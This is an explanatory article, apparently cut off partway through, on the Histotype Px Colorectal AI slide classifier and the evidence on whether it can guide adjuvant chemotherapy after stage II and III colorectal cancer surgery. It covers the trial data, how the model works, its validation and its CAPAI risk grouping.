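# Histotype Px Colorectal: an AI biomarker for deciding on chemotherapy after colorectal cancer surgery

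## What was reported in November 2026, and what decision is the test meant to help with?

Histotype Px Colorectal is software that reads a digitised slide of a surgically removed bowel tumour and estimates how likely the patient is to die of the cancer. The Norwegian company DoMore Diagnostics makes it to help decide whether the patient should have adjuvant chemotherapy, which is given after surgery to kill cancer cells that may remain in the body. Colorectal cancer (cancer of the colon or rectum) is the third most common cancer in the world. The National Cancer Institute's *Colon Cancer Treatment (PDQ®)*, a US reference summary for doctors, reports about 1.93 million new cases and 904,000 deaths in 2022.

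On 3 November 2026, the health-technology outlet ICT&health published *AI biomarker could improve colorectal cancer treatment* (2026), which presented the software as a way for oncologists to find patients who are likely to benefit from chemotherapy. The developers told the outlet that the test takes minutes, runs on equipment that digital pathology laboratories already have, and uses up no extra tissue. The company also estimates that better selection could spare up to 250,000 patients a year from unnecessary chemotherapy. However, the software estimates a patient's risk, which is different from how the patient will respond to a drug.

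The article covers a commercial project with EU funding. DoMore Diagnostics coordinates the Histotype Px project, and the money comes from the European Innovation Council's Accelerator, which offers small companies a mix of grants and investment. In the Euronews report *This AI tool could spare cancer patients from chemotherapy they don't need*, Min traces the company to a research collaboration between Oslo University Hospital, Oxford University and University College London. *Diagnostic software for reliable personalised cancer treatment*, the project's entry in the European Commission's research database, CORDIS, contains most of the claims that ICT&health reported, including the 250,000 patients.

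The November 2026 coverage was prompted by this project, not by a new trial. ICT&health refers only to "clinical validation studies", and the publications listed in CORDIS's *Precision biomarker based on digital pathology and artificial intelligence* date from 2024 and 2025, most of them short abstracts from medical conferences. In its progress report for June 2024 to May 2025, which CORDIS published under the same title, the company called the test's documented performance very solid but said the test needs more clinical validation before it can enter treatment guidelines. It added that doctors need much stronger evidence to advise a patient to go without chemotherapy than to add a new treatment. That is the right standard, so it is natural to begin with the size of the benefit at stake.

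### The stages and the pathologist's report

The stage of a bowel cancer describes how far it has spread. In stage I the tumour has not grown beyond the muscle layer of the bowel wall. In stage II it has grown through that layer but has not reached the lymph nodes, the small glands that filter fluid from the tissues. In stage III it has reached nearby lymph nodes, and in stage IV it has spread to distant organs such as the liver. Histotype Px Colorectal is for stages II and III, which account for roughly half of all patients at diagnosis.

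Surgery is the main treatment for both. The surgeon removes the affected length of bowel, usually with at least 5 cm on either side of the tumour, along with the tissue that holds its lymph nodes. A pathologist then examines the specimen and records, above all, the T stage and the N stage. The T stage describes how deep the tumour has grown. T3 means it has passed through the muscle layer, and T4 means it has broken through the outer surface of the bowel or grown into a neighbouring organ. The N stage describes how many lymph nodes contain cancer: N0 means none, N1 means one to three, and N2 means four or more. The usual minimum is to examine twelve nodes, because a pathologist who checks only six and finds no cancer may have missed an affected node.

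The report also covers how abnormal the cells look (the grade), whether cancer has entered blood vessels, lymph vessels or nerves, whether the tumour has perforated the bowel, and how close it comes to the edges of the removed tissue. Finally, the laboratory checks whether the tumour has lost mismatch repair, the system cells use to correct copying errors in their DNA. About 15 to 18% of stage II and 9 to 10% of stage III colon cancers have lost it, according to *Paradigm Shifts in Perioperative Management of Colorectal Cancer*, a review of current treatment by Yoshikawa, Ooki and colleagues (2026). These patients do better than others. Among patients whose tumour samples were analysed from QUASAR, a large trial of mostly stage II patients, the cancer came back in 11% of those with mismatch-repair-deficient tumours and 26% of the rest, according to *Confirmation that somatic mutations of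 beta-2 microglobulin correlate with a lack of recurrence*.

Outcomes vary widely among patients with the same stage of colorectal cancer. Five-year survival after surgery alone is 68 to 83% in stage II and 45 to 65% in stage III. DoMore Diagnostics' test is meant to sort patients within each stage more finely by risk.

### Who receives chemotherapy, and for how long

Chemotherapy is standard for anyone with stage III colon cancer who is fit enough to have it. It combines a fluoropyrimidine, a drug that stops cells from making DNA properly, with oxaliplatin, a platinum compound that damages their existing DNA. Vanderbilt Health's *Colorectal Cancer*, a guide for patients, lists FOLFOX and CAPOX as the two most common regimens. FOLFOX consists of fluorouracil, folinic acid and oxaliplatin every two weeks. CAPOX uses capecitabine, a fluoropyrimidine tablet, with oxaliplatin every three weeks.

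The chemotherapy course used to last six months. IDEA, a pooled analysis of six trials with 12,834 stage III patients, compared three months with six. After three years, 74.6% of patients in the three-month group were alive without recurrence, against 75.5% in the six-month group. The investigators had set in advance how much worse the short course could be and still be acceptable, and the overall result did not meet that condition. Yoshikawa and colleagues report that the result depended on the drugs used. Three months of CAPOX gave similar results to six (75.9% and 74.8%), while three months of FOLFOX did worse than six (73.6% and 76.0%). *Final Overall Survival Results of the IDEA Collaboration*, in The ASCO Post, reports that five-year survival differed by 0.4 percentage points between the short and long courses.

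US doctors already adjust the length of chemotherapy for stage III colon cancer to the patient's risk, which they can judge from the pathologist's report alone. CancerConnect's *NCCN Recommends Shorter Chemo for Stage III Colon Cancer to Reduce Neurotoxicity* gives the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres. Patients with T1 to T3 tumours and N1 nodes count as low-risk, and their preferred treatment is three months of CAPOX or three to six months of FOLFOX. Those with a T4 tumour or N2 nodes have three to six months of CAPOX or six months of FOLFOX.

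In stage II the starting point is the opposite. Baxter, Kennedy and colleagues reviewed six randomised trials and 21 observational studies for the American Society of Clinical Oncology's guideline, *Adjuvant Therapy for Stage II Colon Cancer*. They do not recommend routine chemotherapy for patients outside the high-risk subgroups; patients with T4 tumours should have the offer. European guidelines from 2020 use three tiers:

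- Low-risk patients have follow-up only.
- Patients with a lesser risk factor, such as high grade, invasion of vessels or nerves, or a blocked bowel, have six months of a fluoropyrimidine, provided that their tumour has intact mismatch repair.
- Patients with a T4 tumour, fewer than twelve examined nodes or several lesser risk factors may have oxaliplatin as well.

Mismatch repair also affects the decision. Stage II patients whose tumours lack it have a low risk of recurrence and seem to gain little from a fluoropyrimidine alone, so doctors usually omit chemotherapy unless other features are worrying. For stage III tumours that lack it, guidelines now include immunotherapy alongside chemotherapy. Oncology Nursing News (2026) reports that the 2026 guidelines recommend molecular testing of every stage II and III tumour, partly to find patients with a mutation in the gene PIK3CA, who benefit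 from daily aspirin. Any new test would therefore add to several factors that doctors already consider.

Practice is also less uniform than the company suggests. In its progress report for the EU, the company says most patients receive chemotherapy in order to "do everything we can". That is hard to reconcile with a guideline that advises against routine chemotherapy for stage II. In figures from Ontario, 68% of stage III patients in their seventies had chemotherapy, compared with only 24% of those over eighty.

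### How to read the survival figures

Studies of Histotype Px Colorectal mostly report cancer-specific survival, the share of patients who have not died of the cancer by a given time. Suppose that 100 patients have surgery and that within five years 20 die of bowel cancer and 10 of heart disease. Overall survival is 70%. Cancer-specific survival is close to 80%, because it leaves the heart deaths out of the tally. (The exact figure is slightly lower, since the people who died of heart disease were at risk of dying of cancer for only part of the time.)

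The distinction between cancer-specific and overall survival matters in practice because colorectal cancer mostly affects older people. One pooled analysis of trials found no significant benefit from adding oxaliplatin in patients aged 70 or older. In a later, larger analysis of 17,909 patients, Yoshikawa and colleagues accounted for the many older patients who die of something else first, and reported that cancer recurred at a similar rate in older and younger patients on oxaliplatin-based treatment. But for a patient with heart failure, overall survival may matter more than cancer-specific survival.

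The other recurring measure is the hazard ratio, the rate of an event in one group divided by the rate in another. It is hard to interpret without knowing how many patients die in the better group. If patients in group A die of cancer at a rate of 2 per 100 per year and patients in group B at 6 per 100, the hazard ratio for B against A is 3. If those rates hold steady, cancer-specific survival after five years is about 90% in A and 74% in B. If the rates were instead 0.2 and 0.6 per 100, the hazard ratio would still be 3, but survival would be about 99% in A and 97% in B, a difference that would hardly change anyone's treatment.

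The figure the company cites most often is a hazard ratio above 10, which appears in both the project's CORDIS entry and its progress report there. If the hazard ratio were constant at exactly 10 and 97% of the low-risk group survived, 74% of the high-risk group would survive. That would be a useful separation. However, the ratio compares one risk group with another and doesn't show how treated patients fare compared with untreated ones. That evidence has to come from trials of chemotherapy itself.

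### What chemotherapy adds, and what it does to patients

Evidence for chemotherapy in stage III disease dates back to INT-0035, a US trial that compared fluorouracil and levamisole, an older partner drug, with surgery alone. Chemotherapy significantly improved survival in stage III but not in the small stage II group. Based on such trials, the accepted estimate is that a fluoropyrimidine alone lowers the risk of death in stage III by 10 to 15 percentage points, and that adding oxaliplatin lowers it by another 4 to 5. The oxaliplatin estimate is consistent with the MOSAIC trial, in which 72.9% of stage III patients on FOLFOX were alive six years after treatment, compared with 68.7% of those on fluorouracil and leucovorin (another name for folinic acid).

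Together that makes 14 to 20 points. This total combines results from two generations of trials, because the trials of oxaliplatin compared it with older chemotherapy rather than with surgery alone. The older trials also enrolled patients when scanning and surgery were cruder. Today's patients seem likely to have a lower risk to begin with, which would probably make their absolute gain somewhat smaller too.

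In stage II, the benefit of chemotherapy is small enough that trials have disagreed over whether it exists. QUASAR is the main evidence in favour. Its investigators enrolled 3,239 patients for whom the value of chemotherapy was uncertain, 91% of them in stage II, and randomly assigned them to fluorouracil with folinic acid or to observation. Chemotherapy raised five-year survival by 3.6 percentage points. *A prospective randomised phase III trial of adjuvant chemotherapy with 5-fluorouracil*, which tested much the same drugs in stage II alone, found no significant effect on survival. *Prognostic and Predictive Model for Stage II Colon Cancer Patients* describes the same conflict among pooled analyses. An analysis of seven trials found no benefit, while an analysis of twelve found a hazard ratio for death of 0.81, or about a fifth fewer deaths, with regimens that doctors no longer recommend.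 A real but small effect would produce this pattern, because only very large trials can detect a difference of three or four percentage points. Folprecht, Stasik and colleagues (2026), in *Chemotherapy for patients with circulating tumour DNA-positive, stage II colon cancer (CIRCULATE)*, also call the benefit in unselected stage II patients limited.

Chemotherapy also causes harm. According to the company's account in CORDIS, it puts up to half of patients in hospital with serious side effects, kills up to 1% and leaves 30% with chronic health problems. Trial figures vary widely. In the stage II fluorouracil trial, only 4.5% of treated patients had side effects of grade 3 or 4, meaning severe or life-threatening. In CIRCULATE, 48% had side effects of grade 3 or worse and one patient died of the treatment, according to OncoDaily's *CIRCULATE at ASCO 2026*. That is close to the company's "up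 to half", though a grade 3 side effect does not always require a hospital stay. Some of the deaths are preventable. Between 3 and 5% of people have too little of the enzyme that breaks down fluoropyrimidines, so a normal dose can poison them, and European regulators recommend testing for this before treatment.

Oxaliplatin causes the longest-lasting harm by injuring the sensory nerves of the hands and feet. Patients feel numbness, tingling or pain, and the damage builds up with each cycle. CancerConnect reports that in the IDEA trials, 48% of patients had nerve toxicity with six months of FOLFOX and 45% with six months of CAPOX, compared with 17% and 15% with three months. Some patients recover after the drug stops, so these figures include injuries that were not permanent. Oncologists are supposed to stop oxaliplatin once symptoms go beyond mild, to keep them from becoming permanent. The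 company's figure of 30% for chronic problems is plausible for six months of treatment but probably too high for three. Shorter courses have already removed part of the harm that a test like this one could prevent.

### Do nine in ten treated patients gain nothing?

Sources word the claim differently. According to the EU project's entry, up to 90% of patients who have adjuvant chemotherapy get no benefit from it, but the entry doesn't specify which cancer. Pathology in Practice's *DoMore Diagnostics and Proscia partner on personalised treatment for colorectal cancer patients* applies the figure to stage II and III colorectal cancer combined. The company gave Euronews separate figures of 96 to 98% for stage II and 80% for stage III.

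If chemotherapy raises survival by 4 percentage points, about 4 of every 100 treated patients are alive because of it, and the rest would have had the same outcome without it.

| Patients and treatment | Gain in survival (percentage points) | Share with no gain | Company's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly stage II, fluorouracil (QUASAR) | 3.6 | 96% | 96–98% |
| High-risk stage II, fluorouracil | 3–5 | 95–97% | 96–98% |
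| Stage III, fluoropyrimidine alone | 10–15 | 85–90% | none given |
| Stage III, with oxaliplatin | 14–20 | 80–86% | 80% |

The separate figures for each stage are well supported, and the company's 80% for stage III is based on the largest benefit from chemotherapy that the trials support. The combined 90% is less certain because it depends on the mix of patients. If four in five treated patients have stage III disease and gain 17 percentage points, the middle of the range, and the rest have stage II disease and gain 4, the average gain is about 14 points and 86% of patients gain nothing. To reach 90%, a little over half of the treated patients would need to have stage II disease, which would be unusual because guidelines reserve chemotherapy for a minority of stage II patients. "Up to 90%" is therefore defensible as an upper limit but somewhat high as a description of typical practice.

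"Nothing" is also too strong, because the calculation is based only on who is alive on a particular date. A patient whose cancer returns two years later than it otherwise would have, but who dies before that date, is counted as having no gain.

A larger problem is that the 90% includes two different groups of patients. If 55 of 100 stage III patients would be alive after five years with surgery alone, a figure in the middle of the known range, chemotherapy raises that to 72. Of the 83 patients who don't owe their survival to chemotherapy, 55 would have survived anyway and 28 die despite it. Software that recognises low-risk tumours could at best identify the 55. A good risk estimate would class the 28 as high-risk, so their doctors would treat them, although they benefit no more than the 55 do. Even a test that judged risk perfectly could therefore spare chemotherapy for only about two-thirds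 of the stage III patients whom the company counts as treated in vain.

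## How does the software turn a tissue slide into a prognosis?

The classifier inside Histotype Px Colorectal is DoMore-v1-CRC, which labels a slide of tumour tissue as good prognosis, uncertain or poor prognosis. It receives only the image, without the patient's age, cancer stage or laboratory results. *Deep learning for prediction of colorectal cancer outcome* (Skrede, De Raedt and colleagues, The Lancet, 2020) describes how the researchers built and tested it. They did most of the work at Oslo University Hospital, and five of them have applied for a patent on the method.

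### From tissue block to image tiles

The laboratory fixes the tumour tissue in formalin, embeds it in paraffin wax and cuts a section three thousandths of a millimetre thick. It then stains the section with haematoxylin, which colours cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which colours most of the rest pink. After a pathologist confirms that the section contains tumour, a scanner turns the slide into a whole-slide image. At full resolution, this image is about 100,000 pixels wide and 100,000 high. Its ten billion pixels are far more than a neural network (a mathematical function with very many adjustable values that a computer tunes on examples) can process at once.

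The software starts by finding the tumour. A separate neural network examines a shrunken copy of the image, no more than 1,600 pixels across, and rates how likely each pixel is to show cancer. It does this for eight rotated and mirrored versions of the copy. The software then averages the results, outlines the tumour, removes small isolated areas and fills any holes. The developers trained this network on 1,077 images in which a pathologist had outlined the tumour by hand. They then ran it on more slides, had a pathologist correct the poor outlines, and trained it again on the larger set.

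Next, the software cuts the outlined area into square tiles that do not overlap, once at 40x magnification and once at 10x. All tiles are 512 pixels on each side. A 40x tile covers about an eighth of a millimetre of tissue on each side, enough to show individual cells and their nuclei. A 10x tile covers about half a millimetre on each side and shows how the cells form glands. The training slides produced an average of about 7,000 tiles at 40x and 380 at 10x.

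Scanners differ in how much tissue one pixel covers, so the software rescales the tiles to a common size. It also discards any tile with a corner or the midpoint of an edge outside the tumour outline, so the networks receive little of the tissue around the tumour. Some slides yield no tiles. Of 1,132 patients in the final validation whose slides contained tumour, 22 had no result with one scanner and 13 had none with the other.

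### Learning when only the slide has a label

An image-recognition network normally learns from labelled examples. Here the only label is the patient's outcome, and it covers thousands of tiles. When a patient dies of the cancer, nobody can say which tiles show the growth responsible. Labelling all of that patient's tiles "poor" would teach the network that harmless-looking patches are dangerous too.

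Multiple instance learning is a way around this problem. As Matzko, Kucukgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology*, explain, it treats the slide as a "bag" of image patches and attaches the label to the bag. This also saves labour, because hospitals routinely record outcomes for patients, whereas somebody would have to label tiles by hand. In DoMore-v1-CRC, one round of training works as follows:

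1. The computer draws 64 tiles at random from a slide, and this bag takes the slide's label, good or poor.
2. A network called MobileNetV2 reduces each tile to two numbers.
3. A pooling function merges the 64 pairs of numbers into one pair.
4. A small classification network converts that pair into a probability of poor outcome.
5. The computer compares the probability with the true label and adjusts all three parts slightly to reduce the error.

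Each round uses 32 bags, and training lasts 15,000 rounds at 10x and 30,000 at 40x. Because the correction in step 5 runs through the whole chain, the first network gradually learns to pick out whatever in the tiles helps predict the outcome, without being programmed to detect glands, nuclei or any other specific feature.

A bag of 64 tiles is only about 1% of a typical slide at 40x, and it may miss the region that matters. Skrede and colleagues wanted large bags because they assumed that the label becomes more accurate as the bag gets bigger. To save computer memory, they used all 64 tiles for the prediction but only eight of them to adjust the first network, which takes up most of the memory. After training, the software uses every tile from a new patient's slide to classify it.

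The developers also tried the cruder approach of giving every tile its slide's label. They trained a standard network, Inception v3, this way and averaged the tile scores for each patient. They compared the two networks using the c-index, which measures, across pairs of patients, how often the one with the higher risk score dies of cancer first; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In the validation cohort, DoMore-v1-CRC scored 0.674 and Inception v3 scored 0.654, with widely overlapping margins of error. The networks differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how much multiple instance learning helped. Still, most of the predictive information seems to be in the tissue itself, and a fairly ordinary network can extract much of it.

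### How pooling works

The pooling function in step 3 is called Noisy-AND. Kraus, Ba and Frey (2015), in *Classifying and Segmenting Microscopy Images Using Convolutional Multiple Instance Learning*, designed it for microscope pictures of cells, which experts label according to what most of the cells show. A bag should therefore count as positive once enough of its members are positive. For one class, such as poor outcome, the formula is:

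P = [σ(a(m − b)) − σ(−ab)] / [σ(a(1 − b)) − σ(−ab)]

Here m is the mean of the tile scores, and σ is the S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The network learns b, a soft threshold, during training. The value of a is fixed in advance and sets how steeply P rises as m passes b. The subtractions and the division only rescale the curve so that P is exactly 0 when m is 0 and exactly 1 when m is 1.

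Suppose that a is 10, b is 0.5 and a slide has four tiles, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4. (These values are invented for illustration.) The mean is 0.7, so the first term is σ(10 × 0.2) = σ(2) = 0.881. The other terms are σ(−5) = 0.007 and σ(5) = 0.993. The result is (0.881 − 0.007) / (0.993 − 0.007), or 0.89. The table repeats the calculation for two other slides, and for a lower threshold.

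| Tile scores | Mean | P if b = 0.5 | P if b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

With a threshold of 0.5, one high-scoring tile among four has little effect, whereas taking the highest tile score would rate all three slides at 0.9. Averaging protects the result against stray tiles that show a fold in the tissue or a patch of inflammation, but it could also hide a small, aggressive region in a large tumour. The mean does not depend on the order of the tiles, so the classifier has no information about where in the tumour a tile was or which tiles were neighbours.

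DoMore-v1-CRC calculates two pooled values, one for each outcome, and the classification network turns them into the final score. Newer systems are more elaborate. According to Matzko and colleagues, the leading research methods now start with very large networks already trained on huge collections of slides, and use transformers, the architecture behind chatbots, to combine the tiles. A company with an approved product can't simply switch to such a method, because changing how medical software behaves may require an expensive new certification.

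### From ten scores to three labels

The developers trained five networks at each magnification. All five had the same design and training slides but ended up slightly different because training involves chance. From each training run, the developers kept the version that best ranked a separate set of patients. A new slide therefore gets ten scores, and the software averages the five at 10x and the five at 40x separately.

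The software then compares each average with a threshold, 0.51 at 10x and 0.56 at 40x. The label is poor prognosis if both averages are above their thresholds, good prognosis if neither is, and uncertain if only one is. Suppose the five 10x networks give a slide 0.44, 0.52, 0.49, 0.58 and 0.47, and the 40x networks give it 0.61, 0.55, 0.60, 0.57 and 0.62. The averages are 0.50 and 0.59. Only the second is above its threshold, so the slide is labelled uncertain.

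"Uncertain" means that the two magnifications led to different answers. The software doesn't measure the level of doubt, so a patient whose scores are both just above the thresholds gets the same "poor" label as one whose scores are both 0.95. Using two magnifications did not improve the ranking of patients in the validation cohort, where the 10x networks alone had a c-index of 0.677, against 0.674 for the combination. The second magnification mainly helps to set aside some of the borderline cases.

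The software took a median of 2.8 minutes per patient to go from scanned slide to label on a computer with a consumer graphics card. This supports the company's statement that the test takes minutes, although laboratory staff must first prepare and scan the slide.

### The patients behind the classifier

Skrede and colleagues used four groups of patients.

| Cohort | Patients | Where they came from | Purpose |
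|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 828 | Two Norwegian hospitals, a study in Gloucester and the British VICTOR trial | Teach the networks |
| Tuning | 1,645 | The same four sources | Choose network versions and thresholds |
| Test | 920 | The Gloucester study, with slides from different tissue blocks | Try slides from another laboratory |
| Validation | 1,122 | QUASAR 2, a trial at 170 hospitals in seven countries | Final check under a fixed plan |

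The researchers trained the networks only on patients who were under 85 at surgery and had a clear outcome. A good outcome meant more than six years of follow-up without a recurrence or a death from the cancer. A poor outcome meant death from the cancer between 100 days and two and a half years after surgery. The 100-day minimum presumably excludes deaths related to the operation. Everyone else from the four sources, such as a patient who died of the cancer after four years, went into the tuning cohort.

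Training on the extremes gives the networks cleaner examples, but some "good" patients may have had a recurrence that nobody registered. Records of recurrence were incomplete in Gloucester, and one Norwegian hospital recorded only distant spread. At least 56% of the training patients had no further treatment after surgery, 21% had chemotherapy, and treatment was not recorded for another 21%. The "poor" label therefore doesn't distinguish aggressive tumours from those that chemotherapy failed to control.

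The test cohort was not fully independent of the classifier's development. The Gloucester study enrolled 1,036 patients, and 970 of them had already supplied slides for training or tuning. At least 854 of the 920 test patients must therefore have been among those 970. The test slides came from different pieces of tumour, which a hospital laboratory in Cheltenham had prepared during routine work. The results show whether the classifier works on another laboratory's slides, but provide little evidence of how it performs on new patients. The developers also decided to combine the two magnifications after seeing results from this cohort.

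The validation cohort is much stronger evidence. It came from QUASAR 2, a trial run after the QUASAR trial of fluorouracil, which found that adding the drug bevacizumab to capecitabine after surgery did not improve outcomes. Of the 1,122 patients, 64% had stage III cancer and the rest had stage II with at least one high-risk feature. The developers fixed the thresholds, the main analysis and the statistical tests in a written protocol before anyone compared the slides with the patients' outcomes. But every patient had chemotherapy, so the results describe risk in treated patients. Only later cohorts can show whether the test also works in untreated patients and in other hospitals.

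### What the validation found

The main outcome was cancer-specific survival, and the study compared the uncertain and poor groups with the good group. The developers repeated the analysis on two scanners, a Leica Aperio AT2 and a Hamamatsu NanoZoomer XR. The table gives the hazard ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Group and analysis | Aperio AT2 | NanoZoomer XR |
|---|---|---|
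| Poor, before adjustment | 3.84 (2.72–5.43) | 3.39 (2.36–4.87) |
| Poor, after adjustment | 3.04 (2.07–4.47) | 2.46 (1.65–3.67) |
| Uncertain, before adjustment | 1.89 (1.14–3.15) | 2.42 (1.45–4.03) |
| Uncertain, after adjustment | 1.56 (0.92–2.65) | 1.80 (1.05–3.10) |

The adjustment estimates how the groups would differ if they had the same T stage, N stage and invasion of lymph vessels and veins. It lowers the poor group's hazard ratio by about a fifth to a quarter, so the classifier's result partly overlaps with what is already in the pathologist's report. Most of the hazard ratio remains, which is the main reason to think the test adds information to that report.

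Lymph nodes were still a stronger guide to prognosis. In the same adjusted analysis, patients with four or more affected nodes died of their cancer at almost six times the rate of patients with none. It makes sense to use both kinds of information, and *A clinical decision support system optimising adjuvant chemotherapy for colorectal cancers* (Kleppe, Skrede and colleagues, 2022) later did so in the CAPAI risk groups. The company's hazard ratio above 10 compares the highest and lowest of those groups, and the ratio for the image classifier alone is much lower.

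The result held in both stages but was less certain in stage II, where the decision about chemotherapy is closest. On the Aperio scanner, the hazard ratio for poor versus good prognosis was 4.09 in stage III (2.95 after adjustment) and 2.71 in stage II. The confidence interval for stage II runs from 1.25 to 5.86, so the difference could be anywhere from slight to very large.

Absolute risks give a better sense of what the labels mean for a patient. Within three years, about 4% of the patients with a good label had died of their cancer, compared with 19% of those with a poor label. So four out of five patients in the "poor prognosis" group had not died of it by then, although more would do so later. The poor label picked out 52% of the patients who died of the cancer within three years, and wrongly included 22% of those who did not. If the uncertain group also counts as high-risk, the figures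 rise to 69% and 34%. (The accepted manuscript gives these two definitions the other way round, but the sizes of the groups fit only this reading.)

The choice of scanner changed how many patients the classifier labelled as having a poor prognosis. It gave that label to 270 patients on the Aperio and 393 on the NanoZoomer, or 24% and 35% of those with a result. The two sets of scores agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.956, but the NanoZoomer's were slightly higher and the thresholds stayed the same. Skrede and colleagues described this as a change of label for some patients near the thresholds, but it is a serious problem for a test that may influence whether someone has chemotherapy. The problem is hard to see in the hazard ratios, because the groups can remain well separated when the border between them moves. The developers suggested that specialised laboratories should run the test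 at first, to keep staining and scanning consistent.

### What the networks respond to

DoMore-v1-CRC's labels closely follow the pathologist's grade, which runs from well differentiated (the cells still form recognisable glands) to poorly differentiated (they mostly no longer do). One very experienced pathologist had checked every grade in the test cohort. In that cohort, 76% of well-differentiated tumours were labelled good prognosis and 76% of poorly differentiated tumours were labelled poor prognosis.

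The classifier adds information beyond the grade that pathologists already assign. Three-quarters of the validation patients had moderately differentiated tumours, a category too broad to help with treatment decisions, and the classifier separated patients within it. The labels are also related to T stage. With the Aperio scanner, 37% of T4 tumours had a poor label, against 17% of T3 tumours. A tile from inside a tumour doesn't show how deep the tumour has grown, so presumably tumours that invade further also tend to look different under the microscope.

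Patients whose tumours have lost mismatch repair generally do better than others, yet in the validation cohort the classifier labelled 30% of these tumours as poor prognosis, compared with 23% of the rest. A likely explanation is that such tumours often look poorly differentiated even though they behave less aggressively. If so, the classifier can overestimate risk because of how a tumour looks, and doctors should read its result together with the mismatch repair test.

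*Deep learning-based H&E-derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* (Reitsam, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of what slide-based risk scores reflect. It examined more than 4,000 patients from Germany, Australia and the United States, but its scores came from a different classifier, developed in *End-to-end prognostication in colorectal cancer by Deep Learning* (West, Jiang, Hoffmeister and colleagues, 2024). Like Histotype Px, that classifier uses multiple instance learning, but it gives some tiles more weight than others instead of taking a plain average.

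High scores were associated with poor differentiation, deeper tumours and affected lymph nodes in almost all patient groups. The researchers also reviewed 160 slides by eye, the 20 highest-scoring and 20 lowest-scoring from each of four cohorts. The high-scoring tumours much more often showed budding, in which single cells or tiny clusters break away from the edge of the tumour. They also more often had cancer cells in direct contact with fat, without the usual layer of connective tissue between them. A few of the high-scoring tumours were rare, aggressive types. Many of the low-scoring slides showed early cancers that had barely begun to invade, some with parts of the original benign growth remaining.

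Tumours in contact with fat stood out, with about eight times the odds of a high-risk score in an analysis of 349 patients that adjusted for T stage and lymph nodes. Standard pathology reports do not include contact with fat, so this result may point to a feature that pathologists could start to record. The scores had no clear relation to two other plausible features, the amount of connective tissue in the tumour and the main subtypes that researchers define by gene activity.

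Even so, contact with fat, T stage and lymph nodes together explained only 30% of the variation in scores. Some of the rest may come from features not included in that analysis, such as grade and budding, and some from patterns that have no name yet.

These findings probably apply only partly to DoMore-v1-CRC. Both classifiers give high scores to poorly differentiated tumours, which suggests that they detect some of the same features. But DoMore-v1-CRC discards tiles that cross the tumour outline, so its input may include little of the fat at the tumour's edge. In the two largest cohorts of the 2026 study, tumours that had lost mismatch repair were more common in the low-risk group, whereas in the DoMore-v1-CRC validation they were more common in the high-risk group. Two networks with the same task can evidently rely on different features, so the 2026 study can't substitute for a similar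 study of the commercial product.

Outsiders would find such a study hard to carry out. When a referee for the Lancet paper asked for the program code and the trained networks, the developers replied that they could not release them because they were considering a commercial product. They said they would try to make the slide data public if all the institutions involved agreed. The code and trained networks behind the 2026 study are freely available.

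### Correlations without causes

In a commentary on the Lancet study, Specogna and Sinicrope objected that such a system is "entirely data driven and not trained to understand why" an outcome occurred (quoted in the European Society for Medical Oncology's news item *Computer based biomarker may aid prognosis prediction in colorectal cancer*). They added that researchers pay little attention to how biases in the training data lead to clinical errors that could harm patients. They concluded that automated prognosis was unlikely to remove the need for human experts.

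If one hospital in the training data had more deaths than the others, and its laboratory stained slides slightly darker, a network could learn that dark slides mean a poor prognosis. It would do well on slides from the same hospitals and fail elsewhere, and nothing in its output would show why. Matzko and colleagues warn that validation can miss this kind of error if the new data contain the same accidental pattern.

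Skrede and colleagues acknowledge that the "black-box nature" of deep learning is a well-known disadvantage, and that their classifier uses small-scale features whose biological meaning is unknown. They defend it mostly with empirical evidence that its labels agree with an expert's grading and predicted survival in a trial whose patients were not used in training.

The way they trained the networks also offers some protection, including in the staining example. For each source of patients and each scanner, they showed the networks equal numbers of slides from patients with good and poor outcomes, so recognising the hospital or scanner did not help predict the outcome. They also varied the colours of the tiles at random during training and used slides from more than one laboratory. These measures cannot rule out a misleading pattern within a single hospital. For instance, if older tissue blocks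 had faded and patients treated in earlier years had died more often, a network could still have learned to associate fading with death.

The software can predict risk without a causal explanation, just as doctors used tumour grade long before anyone understood the genetics behind it. But the correlation it relies on has to hold in new patients, and it is doubtful whether the 2020 study tested that thoroughly. The validation patients were new, but the Oslo institute that had prepared most of the training slides prepared theirs too. Although the test slides came from a new laboratory, nearly all of them belonged to patients whose tumours the developers had already used. Neither cohort combined new patients with slides from an unfamiliar laboratory, which is what a hospital adopting the test would have.

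## How is the AI result combined with the pathologist's findings?

The label from DoMore-v1-CRC reflects only how the tumour looks, but a doctor also needs to know how far the cancer has spread. The label is almost unrelated to the spread. In the QUASAR 2 validation cohort, Skrede and colleagues found that 63% of patients with a good label and 67% of those with a poor label had stage III cancer. About one in eight patients with a good label had cancer in four or more lymph nodes, the strongest warning sign in the pathologist's report, while a third of those with a poor label had no affected nodes.

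A doctor who relied on the label alone would therefore misjudge many patients. Combining the label with the stage is useful because the two are only weakly linked, and a label that mostly repeated the stage would add little.

The developers combine the AI result with the pathologist's findings using a method called CAPAI, the Combined Analysis of Pathologists and Artificial Intelligence. Kleppe and colleagues published it in The Lancet Oncology in 2022 as a "clinical decision support system". Later work also uses the name, including *Prognostic value of the combined analysis of pathologists and artificial intelligence (CAPAI)*, a Dutch study by Bakker, Franken and colleagues of patients who had no chemotherapy. In the commercial product, the treating physician combines the software's result with the tumour's stage and the lymph node count, according to *Histotype Px® Colorectal*, Sectra's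 listing in an online marketplace for medical imaging software.

### How CAPAI assigns a risk group

CAPAI is for patients with stage II or III cancer whose surgeon removed all of the visible tumour, with none left at the edges under the microscope. It uses four pieces of information:

- the T stage (T4, or anything lower)
- the N stage (N0, N1 or N2)
- the number of lymph nodes the pathologist examined (more than 12, or 12 and fewer)
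- the slide label (good, uncertain or poor).

The number of lymph nodes examined indicates how reliable the N stage is. CAPAI does not use this count for N2 patients, presumably because examining more nodes could not move them to a higher N category. The cut-off is slightly stricter than the usual minimum of twelve, so a patient with exactly twelve examined nodes meets the guideline but falls into CAPAI's lower category.

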